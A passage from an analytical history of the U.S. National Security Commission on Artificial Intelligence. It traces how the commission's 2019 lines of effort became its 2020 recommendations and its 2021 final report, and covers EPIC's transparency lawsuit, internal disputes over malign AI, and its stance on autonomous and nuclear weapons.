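| Escalation | A warning that AI could speed up escalation and encourage a first strike; a judgment in favor of talks with China and Russia | Firm proposals |
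| International humanitarian law | Statements that American forces should uphold the laws of war | An analysis of how those laws apply to AI weapons |
| Privacy and civil liberties | Surveillance as one of the eight threats; a passage on constitutional rights in the ethics chapter | A consensus judgment |

The commission had largely answered EPIC on risk in general. It wrote that AI without safeguards could be dangerous whoever used it, and that interactions between several AI systems could have catastrophic results. But Congress had asked about the risks of both American and foreign military AI, and most of the report's concrete examples are Chinese or Russian. The commission's answer on humanitarian law was the weakest, because a promise to obey the law does not show whether a particular weapon can comply with it.

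Most of the new material on risk is in the introductory chapter and the ethics chapter, outside the 27 judgments. Only one judgment, on talks with China and Russia, deals directly with the danger of escalation.

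## From six lines of effort to the final report, 2020 to 2021

In March 2020 the commissioners issued their first firm recommendations, arranged by line of effort. They kept the five lines of 2019 as the first five tabs of a memo, *First Quarter Recommendations*, and added ethics as the sixth. A seventh line, on threats from foreign governments and other groups, was classified, and the commission sent its recommendations in a separate annex.

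The commissioners had decided to publish recommendations every quarter instead of holding them for the final report, because Congress was already working on budgets and laws for fiscal year 2021. Lawmakers thus received proposals they could enact, grouped by line of effort. By September, the House version of the defense authorization act included 11 provisions based on the March memo, most of them from the talent line, according to *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), the record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing with four commissioners.

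### Three rounds of recommendations

The research line has the clearest path from a 2019 finding to a 2020 proposal. In March the commission asked Congress to double federal spending on AI research outside defense to $2 billion, from the $973 million requested for the previous year. To illustrate the need, it again cited the National Science Foundation's shortage of money for good proposals, which the research group had heard about in June 2019. Doubling was easier to defend than the interim report's call for investments several times larger. The White House had already promised to double this spending by fiscal year 2022, so on the amount, it and the commission differed mainly by a year.

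The applications line is a more mixed case. The applications group had concluded in September 2019 that AI needed "top-down leadership" to overcome resistance in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. In March the commission proposed a steering committee led by the second-ranking officials of the Defense Department and of national intelligence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Work told the House subcommittee that the committee was modeled on an older Pentagon body, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel. The group's finding may have prompted the proposal, but the design probably owed more to Work's experience as deputy secretary.

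The commission had reached no consensus judgments on ethics in 2019, but it now had recommendations on training, record-keeping, expert advice and checks on whether agencies had the right specialists when they bought AI. The recommendations did not set limits on the use of AI.

At a July event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020), Work counted 43 recommendations in the March memo and 35 in the next round. He described the first round as "low hanging fruit" and the second as the start of bigger ideas. Those ideas included a U.S. Digital Service Academy to train civil servants and a National Reserve Digital Corps of technologists who would work for the government 38 days a year. Defense Daily reported that the commissioners unanimously approved all 35 on 20 July.

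The third round was the largest. The 66 recommendations in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) are spread very unevenly:

| Line of effort | Numbered recommendations, October 2020 |
|---|---|
| Research | 8 |
| Applications | 7 |
| Talent | 28 |
| Protection | 12 |
| Cooperation | 11 |
| Ethics | 0 |

Ethics shared a tab with cooperation. The only new advice on ethics was that the State and Defense departments should promote the commission's "Key Considerations", a set of 32 recommended practices from the second round, within NATO. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported that the commissioners had approved 71 draft recommendations on 8 October, five more than the published report contains. The commission may have merged or dropped some during editing, but this is a guess. MeriTalk also mentioned six lines of effort but listed only five, leaving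 out ethics.

### Who led each line

Each line had a working group with a chair in 2020. NSCAI's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) for the July meeting said that these chairs would present their groups' recommendations, but it did not name them. The commissioners' official biographies in NSCAI's *Appendix F* to the final report do not mention such roles. NSCAI's *Staff List* puts all the research staff in one group, so it does not identify the chairs either.

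The best remaining evidence is the commission's podcast. NSCAI's *National Security Commission on AI* has episodes titled by line of effort, which show who spoke for each one between May 2020 and February 2021:

| Line of effort | Leader in 2020 | Podcast speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Not confirmed | Ford, Chien, Moore |
| Applications | Not confirmed | McFarland |
| Talent | Griffiths | Griffiths, Clyburn |
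| Protection | Not confirmed | Louie, Matheny, Darby |
| Cooperation | Not confirmed | Matheny, Louie |
| Ethics | Horvitz | Horvitz |
| Threats (classified) | Not confirmed | None |

Griffiths told the House subcommittee that she had chaired the commission's work on the workforce. By then her line had held 11 working group meetings and interviewed more than 150 experts. The journalist Craig Smith also attributed the talent proposals to "her line of effort" in the episode notes for *Eye On A.I.*, his own podcast, which seems to have carried the same interviews. A biography from Microsoft, Horvitz's employer, says he chaired the line on ethical and trustworthy AI. Schmidt said at the Brookings event that Horvitz did much of the initial work on the Key Considerations, which is consistent with the biography. Griffiths and Clyburn also served on the ethics line.

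The only commissioners who spoke for the protection and cooperation lines were Matheny, Darby and Louie, the three members of the 2019 international group. This supports the inference that both lines came from that group, although speaking for a line does not prove that someone led it. Ford and Chien, from the 2019 applications group, spoke for the research line, so some commissioners may have changed groups.

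McFarland, rather than Catz, who had chaired the group in 2019, spoke for applications in all three of its episodes. If McFarland had taken over from Catz, the head of a large vendor no longer led the study of government purchasing. That would only partly have removed the concern about conflicts of interest, because by the time of the final report McFarland was a director of SAIC, a government technology contractor, and an adviser to Raytheon's missile division.

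### EPIC's lawsuit

Outsiders could watch the July vote because of a lawsuit. The commission had held five plenaries by January 2020 without announcing any of them in the Federal Register or letting the public in. EPIC had asked for records and access to meetings, and on 27 September 2019 it sued the commission, Schmidt and the Defense Department. It brought the case under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request records from federal agencies, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce and open their meetings and publish their records.

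Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate disclosure in October. But on 3 December he rejected the government's motion to dismiss the claims about records and ruled that the commission was an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission began to release documents the next month.

The commission had lost its argument that it was not an agency. It then argued that, as an agency, it could not be subject to both laws at once and could therefore keep its meetings closed. McFadden rejected this on 1 June 2020. He called the two sets of duties "complementary, not conflicting", because one law required the commission to produce existing records on request, while the other required it to document its work as it went along. He ordered it to give timely notice of meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

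The first open meeting took place seven weeks later. The commission announced it in the Federal Register, promised to post the materials three business days ahead, and invited written comments. Schmidt began the meeting by praising transparency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). In the preface to its *Final Report*, the commission also said it was committed to transparency, citing five public plenaries, about 15 hours of deliberation and more than 700 pages of draft materials. It did not mention that a judge had ordered it to open its meetings. EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020) attributed the open meeting to that ruling, and the timing makes this the better explanation.

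By the date of the ruling, though, the commissioners had already chosen the five lines, added the sixth and issued 43 recommendations. The public gained access to votes on proposals that the working groups had already prepared. The July meeting was scheduled for two and a half hours, which left just over four minutes per recommendation even without opening remarks. A unanimous vote at that pace is weak evidence of how much the commissioners had disagreed earlier. For the final report, they reached consensus at meetings in January and February 2021 and set aside one hour on 1 March for formal approval and closing remarks, according to NSCAI's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2021).

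Public comment came too late to affect the headings. In October 2020, the Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, complained that pandemics were still outside the commission's main lines of effort, although the commission had published special papers on infectious disease. The commission's October report recommended international cooperation on disease monitoring and a broader national biodefense strategy, placing both under the existing protection line, in a section on biotechnology. There is no evidence that the institute's comment prompted their inclusion.

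### The split over malign AI

On 8 October the commissioners disagreed in public about how the government should respond to malign uses of AI, especially disinformation (Nextgov, *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI*, 2020). Their staff had proposed an "offensive approach" that included a Malign Information Detection and Analysis Center with a team of intelligence analysts.

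Schmidt supported everything the staff had recommended and thought it was "probably still not enough". Horvitz also considered the problem one of the most important of the time. Moore doubted that the commission knew how to attack it, because the next harmful uses would be ones nobody could prepare for. McFarland said that the staff had no clear definition of malign AI and that the commission needed to map its characteristics before deciding how to manage the threat.

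Moore's objection would count against preparing for almost any new threat. McFarland's was more practical, because a center for detecting malign information needs a definition of what to look for. Without one, intelligence analysts might end up monitoring ordinary political speech.

The commissioners voted to take the topic out of the October report and return to it later. Work had said in 2019 that he and Schmidt, the chairman, wanted consensus on every recommendation, and here that kept Schmidt from simply getting his way. But it led to a delay and no written dissent, so the October report's recommendations would not show that the commissioners had disagreed. The disagreement did not follow company lines, since Moore worked for Google, which Schmidt had once run.

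Despite the delay, the final report recommends a task force and a round-the-clock operations center to counter disinformation, which is close in purpose to what the staff had wanted.

### Two parts and sixteen chapters

In September 2020 Work still expected the final report to follow the lines of effort closely. He told the House subcommittee that it would cover research, applications, talent, the promotion and protection of technologies, and international partnerships together with ethics. The commissioners eventually arranged the report differently. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", has eight chapters on threats, defense, intelligence and the government's own use of AI. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", has eight more on the wider contest with China and other rivals. Separate "Blueprints for Action" set out steps for government departments.

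The chapters have subject titles and not the names of lines, so the matches here are by subject:

| Line of effort | Part I | Part II |
|---|---|---|
| Research | None | 11: Accelerating AI Innovation |
| Applications | 2: Foundations of Future Defense; 3: AI and Warfare; 5: AI and the Future of National Intelligence | None |
| Talent | 6: Technical Talent in Government | 10: The Talent Competition |
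| Protection | None | 13: Microelectronics; 14: Technology Protection; 16: Associated Technologies |
| Cooperation | None | 15: A Favorable International Technology Order |
| Ethics | 7: Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems; 8: Upholding Democratic Values | None |
| More than one line | 4: Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare | 9: A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation |
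| No 2019 line | 1: Emerging Threats in the AI Era | 12: Intellectual Property |

In the final report, the research and cooperation lines of effort each stayed mostly in one chapter, while applications and protection each became three. The commissioners divided talent between the report's two parts, with the government's own workforce in one and education and immigration in the other. The workforce group had planned a similar division in 2019, with the government workforce first and the general workforce later.

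Two chapters in Part II grew out of the protection line, which by October 2020 had expanded well beyond the chips and export controls it covered in 2019. The commission had recommended a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, which became central to chapter 9. It had also added biotechnology and quantum computing, now in chapter 16, because its mandate covered AI and "associated technologies".

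Chapter 12, on intellectual property, has no counterpart among the 2019 lines or the tabs of March and October 2020. Chapter 1 has a partial counterpart. The interim report listed eight threats in its introduction, and the seventh line studied threats from 2020 onward, but that line was classified, so it is impossible to tell how much it contributed.

The ethics chapters are closer to the interim report's brief discussion of ethics than to the sixth line of effort. That discussion had three components: trustworthy design, ethical use, and rights and liberties. Chapter 7 covers the first and chapter 8 the third. The second, which concerns when to use AI at all, comes up most directly in chapter 4, on autonomous weapons. The Commission may have planned this correspondence, but the three components are also a common way to divide the subject.

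The commissioners' position on privacy had moved considerably since 2019. They now proposed mandatory assessments of AI's risks and effects, an independent auditor and stronger powers for the government's privacy oversight board. EPIC welcomed these as "key safeguards" but objected that the commission had not asked Congress to set any substantive limits on AI, which EPIC had urged it to do. The commission instead left it to a task force to recommend legal restrictions later.

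A match between a line and a chapter also doesn't show where an idea came from. For example, the Digital Service Academy belonged to the talent line, Clyburn presented it to Congress, and it appears in the chapter on government talent. But Schmidt said at the Brookings event that the idea started in a conversation among himself, Work and some members with military backgrounds. Work had belonged to the workforce group in 2019, so the group may have helped develop the idea, but it was apparently not the source.

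### Autonomous weapons

In May 2019, the commissioners gave the applications group the question of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The group's summary of its September meeting does not mention these weapons, and in the interim report the commission only promised to hear different sides. The summaries of recommendations for March and October 2020 do not mention them under applications or ethics either.

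The chairman and vice chairman did discuss them in public. At the Brookings event, Work said he worried most about a machine that could independently order a preemptive or retaliatory strike, which he thought would be extraordinarily destabilizing. He stressed that this was his own view, not the commission's. Schmidt, also speaking for himself, worried that opponents would attack the algorithms that control automatic weapons, and said nobody yet had a way to think about such a situation.

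In September 2020, Schmidt told the House subcommittee that Work did not want weapons that fire without human intervention, and that the military had a "human in the loop" rule for that reason. This overstated the policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean a person must approve each shot. At the same hearing, Work named a United Nations group of government experts as the main forum for deciding what limits to place on such weapons.

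The final report gave autonomous weapons their own chapter. The commissioners opposed a global ban, arguing that it was neither feasible nor in the interest of the United States. They said that countries could not agree on a definition or verify compliance, and that Russia and China would probably not honor a ban. The commissioners also believed that American forces could lawfully use properly tested autonomous weapons when a human commander had authorized their use. EPIC criticized the commission for failing to endorse a ban.

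A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because the difference between a weapon that needs human approval and one that does not may be a line of software. But the commissioners did not treat this problem as decisive everywhere. In the same chapter, they recommended that the United States affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China, which would be just as hard to verify. The two positions are easier to reconcile given that the nuclear promise would require little of the United States, which already kept those decisions in human hands, while a ban on autonomous weapons would require it to give up systems it wanted.

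The nuclear recommendation can also be traced most clearly to the 2019 work. The interim report raised the idea of an agreement on nuclear launches under the cooperation line of effort, although the applications group had received the question of autonomous weapons.
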